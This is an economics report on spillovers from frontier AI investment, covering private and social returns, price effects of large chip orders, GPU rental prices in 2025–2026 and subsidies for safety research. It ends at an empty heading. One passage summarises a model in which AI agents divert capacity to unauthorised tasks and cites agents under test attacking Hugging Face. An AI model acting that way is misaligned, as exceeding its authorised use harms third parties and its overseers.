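# Spillovers from Frontier AI Investment: Private Returns, Social Returns and the Case for Subsidising Safety

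## Private returns, social returns and two kinds of spillover

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. It spends mainly on researchers and on compute, the processing power used to train and run its models, which it buys as chips or rents by the hour. This spending also affects people and firms that had no part in the decision to invest, and economists call those effects spillovers. They matter for policy because a company weighs its own gain when it decides how much to invest, so it may invest too little if outsiders also gain, or too much if they lose.

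Suppose one developer orders several billion dollars' worth of chips and hires fifty researchers, some of them from competitors. Rival developers then bid against a larger buyer for chips and researchers. Chip makers sell more, perhaps at higher prices, and researchers get better offers, including many who never change jobs. When the developer releases a model, customers get a service that may be worth much more to them than its price. Some switch from a rival's product, so the rival loses profit. But the rival's engineers can also learn from studying the new model, and they learn more if one of the fifty researchers later joins them. Bystanders who bought and sold nothing share the risk that someone uses the model for a cyberattack or that it does damage on its own.

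### Spending in 2026

The largest sums come from the companies that run the data centres where developers rent much of their compute. By the end of October 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had forecast a combined $720 billion to $740 billion of capital spending for the year, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than in the same quarter of 2025. Most of that quarter's spending went on chips and server sites, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report in Russian. These totals cover everything the companies build, so they somewhat overstate investment in AI.

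Developers' own spending is harder to measure. Google and Meta both train models and run data centres, so their spending falls into both categories. When a developer rents chips, its payments help to cover machines that already appear in the cloud company's accounts, so adding the two would count the same chips twice. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, but that figure covers the whole company and not AI alone. Training costs show the trend more clearly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) that training costs at the frontier grow about 3.5-fold a year. Spending also varies widely between developers. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

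### Private and social return

The private return on an investment is the gain it brings to the firm that makes it. For a developer that means the extra profit from selling access to a better model, after paying for the chips and the staff. The social return is the gain to everyone, the investor included, net of harm to others. A hospital that reads scans faster with the model adds to the social return, and a firm that loses data in an AI-assisted break-in subtracts from it. A spillover is any effect of the investment on others for which the developer neither receives a payment nor makes one. The wedge is the gap between the social and the private value of one more unit of investment, which is to say the sum of that unit's spillovers:

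wedge = social return − private return = effects on rivals + chip makers + staff + customers + bystanders

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on a model and earns $13 billion from it, a private return of $3 billion. Of the $13 billion, $4 billion is profit that rivals used to make. Customers get $5 billion of value beyond what they pay. Rivals save $2 billion on research by copying what they can see. The developer's chip order raises chip prices, so rivals pay $1 billion more for chips they would have bought anyway, and chip makers receive that $1 billion. Before counting any harm to bystanders, the social return is 3 − 4 + 5 + 2 − 1 + 1, or $6 billion, so the wedge between the social and private returns is $3 billion.

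The next step is to subtract the expected harm to bystanders. If it is $1 billion, the wedge is still positive and the developer has too little incentive to invest. At $5 billion, the project still benefits society slightly, but the wedge is negative, and the developer will also fund projects that do society no good. At $7 billion, the project leaves society worse off, yet the developer still makes $3 billion. Whether the developer invests too much or too little can therefore depend on the expected harm, which nobody knows how to measure well. The other terms are uncertain too, and economists who have tried to estimate social returns have had to infer them indirectly.

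The comparison between private and social returns goes back to *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) by the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou. According to Medema's (2020) history of the idea, *“Exceptional and Unimportant”?*, Pigou compared the "net product" that an investor receives with the net product that society receives, and found that they diverge wherever part of the result goes to other people. His examples included smoke, lighthouses and scientific research. Pigou saw a case for state action where the two diverged, most obviously through "bounties and taxes". A subsidy for AI safety would be a bounty in this sense.

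### Effects through prices and effects outside them

The $1 billion that moved from rivals to chip makers dropped out of the sum above because it was a pecuniary externality, an effect on others that works only through market prices. Examples include the higher price that rivals pay for chips after a large order and the higher salary that they must offer to keep a researcher. A technological externality works outside prices, as when a rival picks up a training method for free or an AI system damages a stranger's computers after getting into them. "Technological" here refers to what a firm can produce from given inputs, so a rise in the price of a very advanced chip still counts as pecuniary. As a rough test, an effect is technological if it would remain with every price held fixed.

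In a 1931 article on cost curves and supply curves, Jacob Viner distinguished spillovers that pass through prices from technological ones. According to Berta (2017), in *On the definition of externality as a missing market*, this cleared up a long-standing confusion, because price effects do not by themselves make a competitive market inefficient, since one side's loss is the other side's gain, whereas technological effects do. Scitovsky (1954), in *Two Concepts of External Economies*, restated the distinction, arguing that "direct interdependence", meaning the ways people and firms affect one another without going through the market, makes markets inefficient. Gains and losses from price effects cancel only under fairly demanding conditions, including well-functioning competition, and the chip market may not meet them.

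Scitovsky did not think technological externalities between firms mattered much. According to Medema, he thought that convincing examples from industry were rare, and that the patent system had made a firm's gains from someone else's free invention unimportant. Neither reason applies easily to AI. Epoch AI describes knowledge reaching competitors through gossip among researchers, job changes, and engineers who rebuild a method from public information. Several developers released similar models within months of OpenAI's o1, the first "reasoning" model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers). Patents seem to have done little to slow this spread.

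Scitovsky's other concept comes from the theory of industrialisation. Price effects matter there, as Berta explains, because the problem is how to divide savings among possible investments, and the private profit on one investment is no longer a sufficient guide. The claim that today's big chip orders will make chips cheaper for everybody later belongs to this concept. It describes a large price effect, but one that cannot simply be classed as a harmless transfer.

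### The effects sorted

| Effect | Type | Who gains, who loses | Sign for society, and where people dispute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip prices | Pecuniary | Rivals lose at first; chip makers gain | About zero as a transfer. Disputed: prices may later fall and turn the rivals' loss into a gain, and the transfer may not cancel |
| Researchers' wages | Pecuniary | Rivals and universities lose; staff gain | About zero as a transfer. Disputed if higher pay draws people from more useful work |
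| Knowledge carried by staff | Technological, except for what the new employer pays for it | New employer gains; old employer may lose its lead | Usually positive. Disputed where the knowledge also speeds up dangerous capabilities |
| Knowledge read off released models | Technological | Rivals gain; the investor may lose sales | Usually positive. Disputed for the same reason, and because copying can discourage the investor |
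| Profit taken from rivals | Pecuniary | Investor gains; rivals lose | Zero in itself, but it makes the private return larger than the social one |
| Customers' gains | Mostly pecuniary | Customers gain | Positive for new uses; a transfer where an existing service merely gets cheaper |
| Risk to third parties | Technological | Bystanders lose | Negative. The size is in dispute far more than the sign |

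Two of the pecuniary rows affect the wedge differently. A rise in chip prices moves money from rivals to chip makers. Both are outsiders to the investment, so the two entries cancel. Business stealing, in which the developer takes profit from rivals, moves money from outsiders to the developer. This makes society no richer, but the developer counts the whole amount as a reason to invest, so business stealing pushes towards too much investment.

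Knowledge carried by staff is hard to classify. A rival that hires a researcher away pays for at least part of what the researcher knows. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year. But the salary goes to the researcher, not to the company that paid for the experiments, and the new colleagues learn things that the contract does not list. The largest companies can also benefit from smaller ones. Epoch AI points out that people also move from smaller developers and universities to the largest companies, and that the large companies read the small ones' published work.

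Lists of AI's side effects often mix pecuniary and technological spillovers. The table of possible externalities in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes both rising utility prices near data centres and catastrophic risk from frontier development. When a data centre raises demand for electricity, households pay more and power sellers gain, which is a pecuniary effect. When taxpayers fund the grid upgrade that the data centre needs, they bear a real cost that the developer avoids. Catastrophic risk is the clearest technological case, since private companies keep the gains while society and future generations bear the risk.

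The sign of the total wedge can change with small alterations to the assumptions, as a recent theoretical paper shows. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which firms hand their AI capacity to autonomous agents, and the agents may divert some of it to a task that nobody authorised. The more they divert, the likelier a loss that hits everyone. Each firm takes wages and this common risk as given, and so overlooks three consequences of expansion:

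- When all firms add capacity, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and agents divert more.
- A higher common risk lowers the reward for useful work, which encourages further diversion.
- More diversion raises the probability of the loss itself.

With a single sector, and under the conditions Pinter sets out, all three count against investment, and a small coordinated cut in capacity makes people better off. With two sectors, software and consumer devices, Pinter finds a numerical example with the opposite result. Extra capacity in the device sector makes software relatively scarce, which raises its price and draws enough agents in software firms back to useful work that total diversion falls. In this example, the market invests too little in the device sector.

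Both results come from a model with assumed parameters, and neither is an estimate for the actual AI industry. Each firm in the model is also too small to affect another's profits, so business stealing plays no role. The narrower point that carries over is that a price change can do real good or harm when it alters how much risk firms or their AI agents create. Pinter's example of one firm's AI agents imposing costs on another is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing.

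### Two questions

This bears on two questions. The first is whether heavy investment by one frontier developer lowers its rivals' costs on balance, given that it makes chips and researchers more expensive in the first months but later brings cheaper chips and free knowledge. If it does, the second is whether that would justify public money for safety spending. Safety spending means the money and compute that go into making AI systems less likely to cause harm, through alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend), testing and security.

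Spillovers that lower rivals' costs do not necessarily make AI safer. Rivals with cheaper compute and borrowed methods can build capable models sooner, and some may spend part of the saving on safety, but nothing obliges them to. A case for paying developers to do safety work therefore has to show that safety work has spillovers of its own. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety research produces mostly intangible results, which leak to others more readily than machines do, and that exploratory research also needs a large outlay before anyone knows whether it will succeed. On that argument, developers will do too little exploratory research. They have much better reasons to fund small improvements to methods their products already use, and it remains unclear how much of the remaining safety work is exploratory and how much is incremental. If most of it is incremental,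 the spillover argument supports a much smaller subsidy.

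## When a change in price is a market failure

Scitovsky treated price effects as harmless in a competitive market but important in a country still building up its industries. Later economists worked out more exactly when price effects make society richer or poorer. They define a market failure as a situation in which using the same resources differently could make somebody better off and nobody worse off, and an ordinary price change does not create one.

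### Why the gain and the loss cancel

Suppose a developer rents so much compute that the market price of a chip-hour, the use of one chip for one hour, rises from $2.00 to $2.20. A rival that rents a million hours now pays $200,000 more, which goes to the companies that rent out the chips. This harms the rival, which may have to drop a project to find the money. But the sellers can spend the extra $200,000, and the world has as many chips as before.

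The rival will probably also rent less. Say it gives up 50,000 hours, which the developer takes over. Those hours were worth between $2.00 and $2.20 each to the rival, so it loses about $0.10 on each, or $5,000 in total. It also pays an extra $190,000 for the hours it keeps. The sellers still collect an extra $0.20 on all million hours, or $200,000, so the rival and the sellers together gain $5,000. If the price rise and the cutback were half as large, the transfer from the rival to the sellers would halve to about $100,000, but the net gain would fall to a quarter, or $1,250. Economists therefore ignore the net gain when they study small changes, and call the transfer the first-order effect.

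In symbols, let h be the hours the rival rents, p the price of an hour and V(h) the value the rival gets from its hours. Its profit is V(h) − p·h. If the price rises by a small amount dp and the rival changes its hours by dh, its profit changes by

(V′(h) − p)·dh − h·dp

where V′(h) is the value of the last hour. The rival already rents hours up to the point where the last one is worth exactly its price, so the bracket equals zero and only −h·dp remains. A seller that supplies s hours at a total cost of C(s) earns p·s − C(s), and its profit changes by

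(p − C′(s))·ds + s·dp

where C′(s) is the cost of the last hour. A competitive seller supplies hours until the last one costs as much as it earns, so this bracket is also zero and +s·dp remains. Adding up all buyers and sellers gives (total s − total h)·dp. This is zero, because every hour that somebody sells is an hour that somebody rents.

Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, turned this argument into a test. Suppose a government puts a small tax on one good and pays every household just enough to keep it as well off as before. If the government has money left over, the economy was inefficient, because sharing out the surplus could make everyone better off. In a competitive economy with no other taxes, no pollution and no missing information, nothing is left over, because the tax changes many prices but the resulting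 gains and losses cancel. In such an economy, a small chip tax meant to protect rivals from higher compute prices could not help anyone without hurting someone else.

The test assumes that firms and households take prices as given and do the best they can at those prices, which makes the brackets zero. It also assumes that supply equals demand and that all profits go to people inside the economy. The assumption about profits always holds for the world as a whole, but it may not hold for one country. If a country's developers rent chips from foreign companies, the country loses when chip-hours become more expensive, even if the world does not. A government that cares mainly about its own residents may therefore have a reason to worry about a price change that is harmless globally.

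Cancelling gains against losses also treats a dollar as worth the same whoever holds it. *Sufficient Statistics Revisited* (Kleven, 2020) separates the total effect of a reform into efficiency and equity. A rise in chip prices that moves money from a university laboratory to a very profitable chip maker does not change efficiency, but people can still object to it as unfair.

### Thinner margins and lower costs

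Suppose the price of a chip-hour falls from $2.00 to $1.80. If an hour still costs the seller $1.50 to provide, the seller's margin falls from $0.50 to $0.30. The rival saves $200,000 on its million hours and the seller earns $200,000 less, so the saving is a transfer. If the price fell because the seller's cost dropped from $1.50 to $1.30, the margin stays at $0.50 and the rival's saving is not a loss to anyone else. The million hours use $200,000 less in electricity, equipment and labour, which can go to other uses.

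The rival saves the same amount whether the price falls because the seller's costs fell or because its margin shrank. If the price fell by $0.20 a unit while the cost fell by $0.05, a rival buying a million units saves $200,000, but only $50,000 of that is a gain to society. The other $150,000 comes out of the seller's profit. Falling chip prices are therefore weak evidence of gains to society without data on costs or margins.

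The parties may also have already taken a real saving into account. Suppose the developer's order lowers the chip maker's costs because the chip maker gets better at making chips as it makes more of them. If no other chip maker learns from this, the chip maker can expect to save $200,000 on the next million hours' worth of chips. It has a reason to compete for the order and could take up to $200,000 off the developer's price. Such a discount pays the developer for the saving, so no spillover is left, although society is still $200,000 richer. If competition later forces the chip maker to cut its prices to the developer's rivals, those rivals receive part of a gain that the chip maker counted when it took the order.

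The result changes if four chip makers of equal size share the same suppliers, and what one of them learns soon reaches the other three. The maker that takes the order expects only $50,000 of the $200,000 saving, so it will offer a discount of at most that much. The other $150,000 is a spillover, because neither party to the order has a reason to count it. Large chip orders therefore produce a spillover of this kind only if they lower costs and other makers benefit from what is learned.

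### Market power

A seller with market power stops supplying hours before the last one costs as much as it earns, because holding back supply keeps the price up. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a paper on blockchains that would put their computing power to work running AI models, includes a simple case. A single seller of compute picks the price that gives it the most profit, and the standard solution to its problem is

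(price − cost) / price = 1 / ε

where ε, the elasticity of demand, is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 2, the price is twice the cost. The paper adds an important caution, which is that the markup applies only to the part of compute that a seller with market power supplies. Suppose that the chip accounts for $1.00 of a $2.00 chip-hour and that half of this $1.00 is the chip maker's markup. If electricity, buildings and staff make up the other $1.00 at cost, an hour costs society $1.50, and the wedge is $0.50 and not $1.00.

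With such a gap between price and cost, society gains even from a price cut that comes entirely out of the seller's margin. In the earlier example, the price falls from $2.00 to $1.80 while the cost stays at $1.50. Suppose the rival responds by renting 100,000 more hours. Each extra hour is worth between $1.80 and $2.00 to the rival and costs $1.50 to provide, so society gains about $0.40 per hour, or $40,000. The $200,000 that the rival saves on its first million hours is still a transfer. A price rise causes a loss to society if the chips then stand idle, because the rival gives up hours that were worth more than they cost to provide.

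Competition between AI models also involves market power, and economists sometimes describe its effects as pecuniary externalities. In the model in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a firm's market share depends on how capable its AI is relative to the whole industry. When a competitor improves, the firm loses market share and what it has already built loses value. The paper sums this up as "my model becomes worthless simply because your model became smarter." One step in the proof assumes the firm holds less than half the market, so the result may not carry over to a dominant firm. The firm's loss comes from business stealing by its competitor, so whether society also loses depends on how firms change their investment when they expect such losses.

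### Costs that fall with industry output

Sometimes a whole industry's costs fall as it grows, although no single firm's growth makes much difference to its own costs. A larger chip industry can support specialised suppliers and a bigger pool of trained engineers, for example. Let Q be the industry's total output in chip-hours and c(Q) the cost of an hour. A buyer pays c(Q). One more hour also lowers the cost of all the others slightly, so its true cost to society is

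c(Q) + Q·c′(Q)

where c′(Q) is negative. The buyer pays too much by −Q·c′(Q), and the industry stays smaller than it should be. As an example, take an industry that sells 10 million hours, in which every extra 100,000 hours lowers the cost by a tenth of a cent. An extra 100,000 hours then saves $10,000 across the industry, or $0.10 for each added hour. That $0.10 is an unpriced benefit of renting compute.

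This saving starts as a technological externality among chip makers, because each one's output lowers the others' production costs. A rival developer receives it as a lower price, so classifying spillovers by how rivals receive them would wrongly label this one pecuniary.

### Complementary innovation

Better chips and better AI software each make it more worthwhile to improve the other. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies*, studied technologies with this property, using semiconductors as an example. A chip maker cannot usually charge customers the full value of an improvement, and a customer whose own inventions raise the demand for chips does not share in the chip maker's extra profit. They concluded that both sides would innovate too little and too late.

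Suppose a new chip design would cost $10 million, earn the chip maker $8 million and be worth another $6 million to AI developers. The chip maker turns it down, although it is worth $14 million in total. A developer may turn down a software project with the same cost and returns, where the $6 million goes to the chip maker through extra sales. Each project would probably be worth more if the other went ahead, so each refusal makes the other more likely.

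A developer and a chip maker can solve part of this problem with a contract to share the cost of a new design, but it is harder to include all the other developers who would later buy the improved chip. When one developer's demand makes a new design profitable, its rivals get the better chip too, without contributing to the decision to develop it. The wedge between private and social returns here applies to research spending, not chip-hours. The theory predicts the direction of the error but not its size.

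### Missing markets

Greenwald and Stiglitz showed that price effects can also matter in competitive markets if people lack information or cannot buy certain kinds of insurance. They thought this applied to "for practical purposes, all economies." In one of their examples, employers know the average quality of job applicants but cannot tell one applicant from another. Anything that raises the average then helps every employer, but applicants ignore that benefit when deciding whether to apply. Greenwald and Stiglitz found that any small tax or subsidy that raises the average does good, because applicants have already weighed their own costs and only the benefit to employers is left out.

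When one AI developer's bidding raises researchers' pay throughout the field, it could also change the quality of the people its rivals hire. If higher pay draws in stronger applicants, rivals hire better people on average, which would offset some of their higher costs, and the bidder would not be paid for that benefit. If it mostly draws in weaker applicants, rivals pay more for weaker hires on average. This effect probably matters more in junior hiring, because employers can judge experienced researchers by their published work.

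Insurance is another market that is often missing. *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete* (Lee and Zeckhauser, 1982) links this gap to the effects that price changes have on others. A contingent claim is a contract that pays out if a specified event happens, such as a sharp rise in the price of chip-hours. A small developer that could buy such a contract would receive money when its costs rose. Without it, the price rise takes money from the developer when a dollar is worth most to it, so the sellers' gain no longer fully makes up for the loss.

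The same theory makes it hard to say when a government should act. Greenwald and Stiglitz conclude that helpful taxes almost always exist, but they leave out the political process that would set them, and they accept that critics may say they have not shown that an improvement is possible in practice. If nearly every economy has some such inefficiency, finding one in the chip market is weak grounds for government action until someone estimates how large it is.

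### Borrowing limits

Some firms cannot borrow enough to fund every profitable project. In *Pecuniary Externalities in Economies with Financial Frictions*, Dávila and Korinek (2016) distinguish two ways in which prices then affect efficiency.

They call the first a distributive externality. It arises when a dollar is worth more to one side of a trade than to the other. For a small price change, its size is

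(difference in the value of a dollar) × (amount traded) × (change in price)

Suppose the rival has a project that would return $1.30 for each dollar spent, but no bank will lend it the money, while the sellers of compute have all the cash they need. When the price of a chip-hour falls by $0.20, the rival saves $200,000 on its million hours and puts it into the project. Society gains $0.30 on each of those dollars, or $60,000. When the price rises by $0.20, society loses the same amount.

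Whether a change in price does harm or good depends on who is short of money. If the seller is a young cloud company with heavy debts and the buyer is one of the richest firms in the world, a lower price does harm. Dávila and Korinek sum up the possible directions as "anything goes." They find that the effect disappears when firms can insure against every risk, because a dollar is then worth the same to both sides.

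The second is a collateral externality, which arises when a firm can borrow only up to a share of the market value of its assets. Say a developer owns 10,000 chips worth $30,000 each and can borrow 60% of their value, or $180 million. If the price of chips drops to $27,000, its borrowing limit falls to $162 million, and it may have to abandon a good project because it is $18 million short. The limits of other developers that borrow against chips fall too. When one of them takes on debt, it does not consider that selling its chips in a bad year would push the price down and lower the others' limits. Firms therefore generally borrow too much, according to Dávila and Korinek, but they may invest either too much or too little. A fall in chip prices that hurts a developer that borrowed to buy chips can still help a rival that rents its compute.

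A crash in chip prices would not by itself be evidence of either externality. Dávila and Korinek show that forced sales of any size can be efficient if firms can insure fully and their borrowing limits do not depend on asset prices.

### The wedge times the change in quantity

One rule covers most of these exceptions. For a small change in prices,

change in social value ≈ w₁·Δx₁ + w₂·Δx₂ + w₃·Δx₃ + …

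where each x is the amount of some activity, such as renting chip-hours or training researchers, Δx is the change in that amount, and w is the wedge on one more unit. If every wedge is zero, the whole sum is zero however much prices move. If some wedges are not zero, the price change matters to the extent that people do more or less of the activities concerned. Greenwald and Stiglitz derive a version in which taxes and externalities are the wedges, and Kleven gives a general modern version.

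Under this rule, the same price change can be a loss or a gain to society. Suppose the price of a chip-hour falls, the rival rents 100,000 more hours, and the seller's price equals its cost. If each extra hour does $0.50 of harm that nobody pays for, perhaps by adding to the risk of cyberattacks, society loses $50,000. If each extra hour instead brings an unpriced benefit of $0.50, perhaps because the rival publishes useful research, society gains $50,000. The rival's saving on the hours it already rented doesn't affect either result.

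Wedges on the same activity add up. The table includes the seller's margin from the earlier example, which averaged $0.40 over the extra hours.

| Wedges on the rival's extra hours | Total wedge per hour | Effect of 100,000 more hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
| Unpriced harm of $0.50 | −$0.50 | −$50,000 |
| Unpriced benefit of $0.50 | +$0.50 | +$50,000 |
| Seller's margin of $0.40 and unpriced harm of $0.50 | −$0.10 | −$10,000 |
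| Seller's margin of $0.40 and unpriced benefit of $0.50 | +$0.90 | +$90,000 |

In the fourth row the seller's market power does some good, because the high price discourages a harmful activity. A regulator that broke up the seller without dealing with the harm would make things slightly worse.

Prices that a government or utility holds below cost also create a wedge between private and social costs. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* gives this as a reason data centres may impose costs that market prices do not reflect, since utilities often keep water cheap so that all residents can afford it. If a utility sells electricity for $0.08 a kilowatt-hour and supplying it costs $0.11, a data centre that uses another million kilowatt-hours leaves others to cover $30,000 of the cost.

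When production gets cheaper for reasons unrelated to the developer, the saving on existing output is a gain on top of the sum. When the developer's order causes the saving, the part that nobody pays the developer for is already counted as the wedge on that order, so adding it again would count it twice. The rule fits less well where insurance is missing, because a firm can benefit from receiving money when it needs it most even if nobody produces more. It does fit the borrowing example, where the rival put $200,000 more into a project with a wedge of $0.30 per dollar, which gives the same $60,000.

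The rule is exact only for tiny changes. For larger ones, Kleven recommends averaging the starting and ending wedges, as in the $0.40 margin, and allowing for any change in how strongly people respond to prices. In his example of a sales tax that rises from 10% to 30%, the starting wedge alone gives 0.09 and the average gives 0.16, so using only the starting wedge would miss much of the loss.

A greater difficulty is that the size of an unpriced harm has to be estimated, and Kleven points out that this may be harder than estimating people's responses to prices. His formula also assumes that the total harm does not affect how much anyone buys. That may be reasonable for car exhaust and driving, but it is doubtful for AI. In Pinter's model, for example, AI agents misuse more capacity as the common risk rises.

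The sum has to include everyone whose behaviour changes. If chip makers cannot produce more for the next year, the rival's 100,000 extra hours must come from some other user. Suppose that user is a third developer whose hours each did $0.20 of unpriced harm. The rival's hours add $50,000 of harm and the third developer's cutback removes $20,000, so society loses $30,000. If both developers' hours were equally harmful, there would be no net loss. While supply is fixed, a change in chip prices mostly changes who uses the chips, so the effect on society depends on how those users differ.

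## How large chip orders raise rivals' costs at first

When an AI developer places a large, unexpected order, chip makers cannot make enough extra chips that month to fill it, so the developer's rivals pay more until production catches up. How much more they pay depends on how quickly production can grow.

### Why supply responds slowly

An AI chip combines a processor, called the logic die, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which is very fast and expensive. Epoch AI estimates that factories make the logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and join it to the memory about 8 weeks before shipping. These delays apply even when the factories have room for the order.

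Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of its capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and logic dies. They used only about 12% of the advanced logic dies. A chip designer that wanted more dies could try to outbid the makers of phones and other products, but very few such buyers were left to outbid for memory and packaging. These shares are rough, because Epoch AI infers the number of chips from companies' revenue and assumed prices.

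Chip production capacity does grow, but only as fast as its slowest stage, and the slowest stage changes over time. Trade estimates used by Epoch AI put the packaging capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. By spring 2026 TSMC's most advanced wafer lines were also short of capacity, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), an article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

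Finished chips then go into servers, and servers into data centres. When memory prices jumped in January 2026, server makers raised their own prices by much more than their costs had risen, according to SemiAnalysis. Some cloud companies then expected lower returns and delayed or dropped new data centres, which reduced the supply of compute for rent.

Power is the other limit. A single AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, and chips sit in warehouses if the local grid cannot supply them, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains. Analysts at S&P Global Energy's parent company estimate that the GPU servers they expect to ship by the end of 2030 will need more than 60 gigawatts of additional data-centre capacity. (A GPU is the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.)

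### From an order to a price

A short formula links the size of an order to the rise in price. Besides the elasticity of demand, it uses the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage by which sellers provide more when the price rises by 1%:

price rise = demand shift / (elasticity of supply + elasticity of demand)

where the demand shift is the percentage by which buyers want more chip-hours at the old price. To see why, suppose the price rises by P per cent. Sellers provide P × (elasticity of supply) per cent more, and buyers want the demand shift minus P × (elasticity of demand) per cent more. The price settles where the two amounts are equal.

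Suppose a developer's order adds 10% to demand, and the elasticity of demand is 0.5.

| Elasticity of supply | Price rise | Extra chip-hours sellers provide | Chip-hours that buyers give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 8% | 2% |

In the weeks after an order, the market is probably close to the first row of the table, and it moves down the rows as factories expand. Later cost reductions are a separate effect and may bring the price below its starting level.

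The elasticities in the table are illustrative, and SemiAnalysis thinks demand is less responsive to price than they imply. It argues that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so rents could rise a long way before users cut back. Its evidence for that return is largely its own experience as a heavy user of Anthropic's Claude, which may not be typical. But if the elasticity of demand were 0.2 and the elasticity of supply 0.1, the same order would raise the price by about a third.

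Supply may also be growing for reasons that have nothing to do with the order. The formula then becomes

price rise = (demand shift − supply shift) / (elasticity of supply + elasticity of demand)

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Rents still rose in 2026, so demand must have grown even faster. An order can also hurt rivals in a year when rents fall, if rents would have fallen further without it.

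### What rents did in 2025 and 2026

The price of a one-year contract for Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis. Each month the firm surveys more than 100 cloud companies and buyers of compute, takes the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the prices they give, and checks it against actual deals. The two prices are the midpoints of that range, which was $1.45 to $1.95 in October and $2.00 to $2.70 in March. In April 2026, the last month in the public price table beside SemiAnalysis's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the range was $2.10 to $2.70, still a little below the $2.50 to $3.10 of early 2024.

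SemiAnalysis also sells the detailed data and helps AI developers find chips to rent, so it knows the market well but has a commercial interest in it. Sources in China's server trade gave a lower estimate, with H100 rents there rising 20% to 30% between October 2025 and April 2026, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026). Rents in China kept rising after that and reached a record in east China in September, according to *H100 Approaches 90,000, H200 Buyout Price Rises for Three Consecutive Days* by SMM, a Shanghai price-reporting company.

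SemiAnalysis's broader H100 index, which mixes the survey with prices from cloud companies and online marketplaces, hardly moved over the same five months. The firm has a good explanation. Cloud companies seldom change their posted prices for on-demand rental, where customers rent by the hour without a contract, so when demand rises they run out of chips before they raise prices. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. A rival would therefore have seen no increase in posted prices but found nothing to rent. Having to wait for chips hurts the rival without bringing the seller the extra revenue that a higher price would.

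From the summer on, the evidence comes from other measures, which do not track one another closely.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year H100 contracts, survey | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | +38% |
| H100 composite index | $2.84 (October 2025) | $2.80 (March 2026) | −1% |
| H100 rentals on Ornn, a compute-trading platform | $2.69 (early August 2026) | $3.28 (early September 2026) | +22% |
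| H200 rentals on Ornn | $4.56 (early September 2026) | $6.53 (late November 2026) | +43% |
| Posted H100 price at the cloud company Nebius | $3.85 (September 2026) | $4.50 (October 2026) | +17% |

The H200 is the H100's successor, and the B200 and B300 belong to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. In the year to late October, Ornn's rents rose by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Most rents fell in the first quarter and recovered only from April or May, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian news report. SemiAnalysis recorded a severe shortage in the first quarter, so the two sources disagree about when the squeeze began.

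Measures of H100 rental prices differ. In mid-October an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The rise in rents over the whole period is much clearer than its size. By 28 November a weekly reading was $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300, and H100 and H200 rents were still rising, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

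Late November also brought the first prominent price cut. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* relays a SemiAnalysis note that SpaceX had lowered its rate for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that analysts at New Street Research thought SpaceX was bringing small customers close to what Anthropic and Google already paid, and did not see the cut as a collapse. If so, small customers had been paying roughly 25% to 50% more than those two companies for similar chips.

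Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that rents were still rising for very large clusters suited to training but falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). SpaceX rents out computing power, so his account needs some caution. If he is right, a developer's large orders now raise costs mainly for the few rivals that need clusters of the same size.

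Orders for the newest chips also raise the cost of renting older ones. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, links the jump in H100 rents in August to companies that rented H100s because they could not get enough Blackwell chips or their successors. Small companies that rent H100s therefore pay more, even if they never wanted the newest chips.

### Long contracts and the buyers left outside

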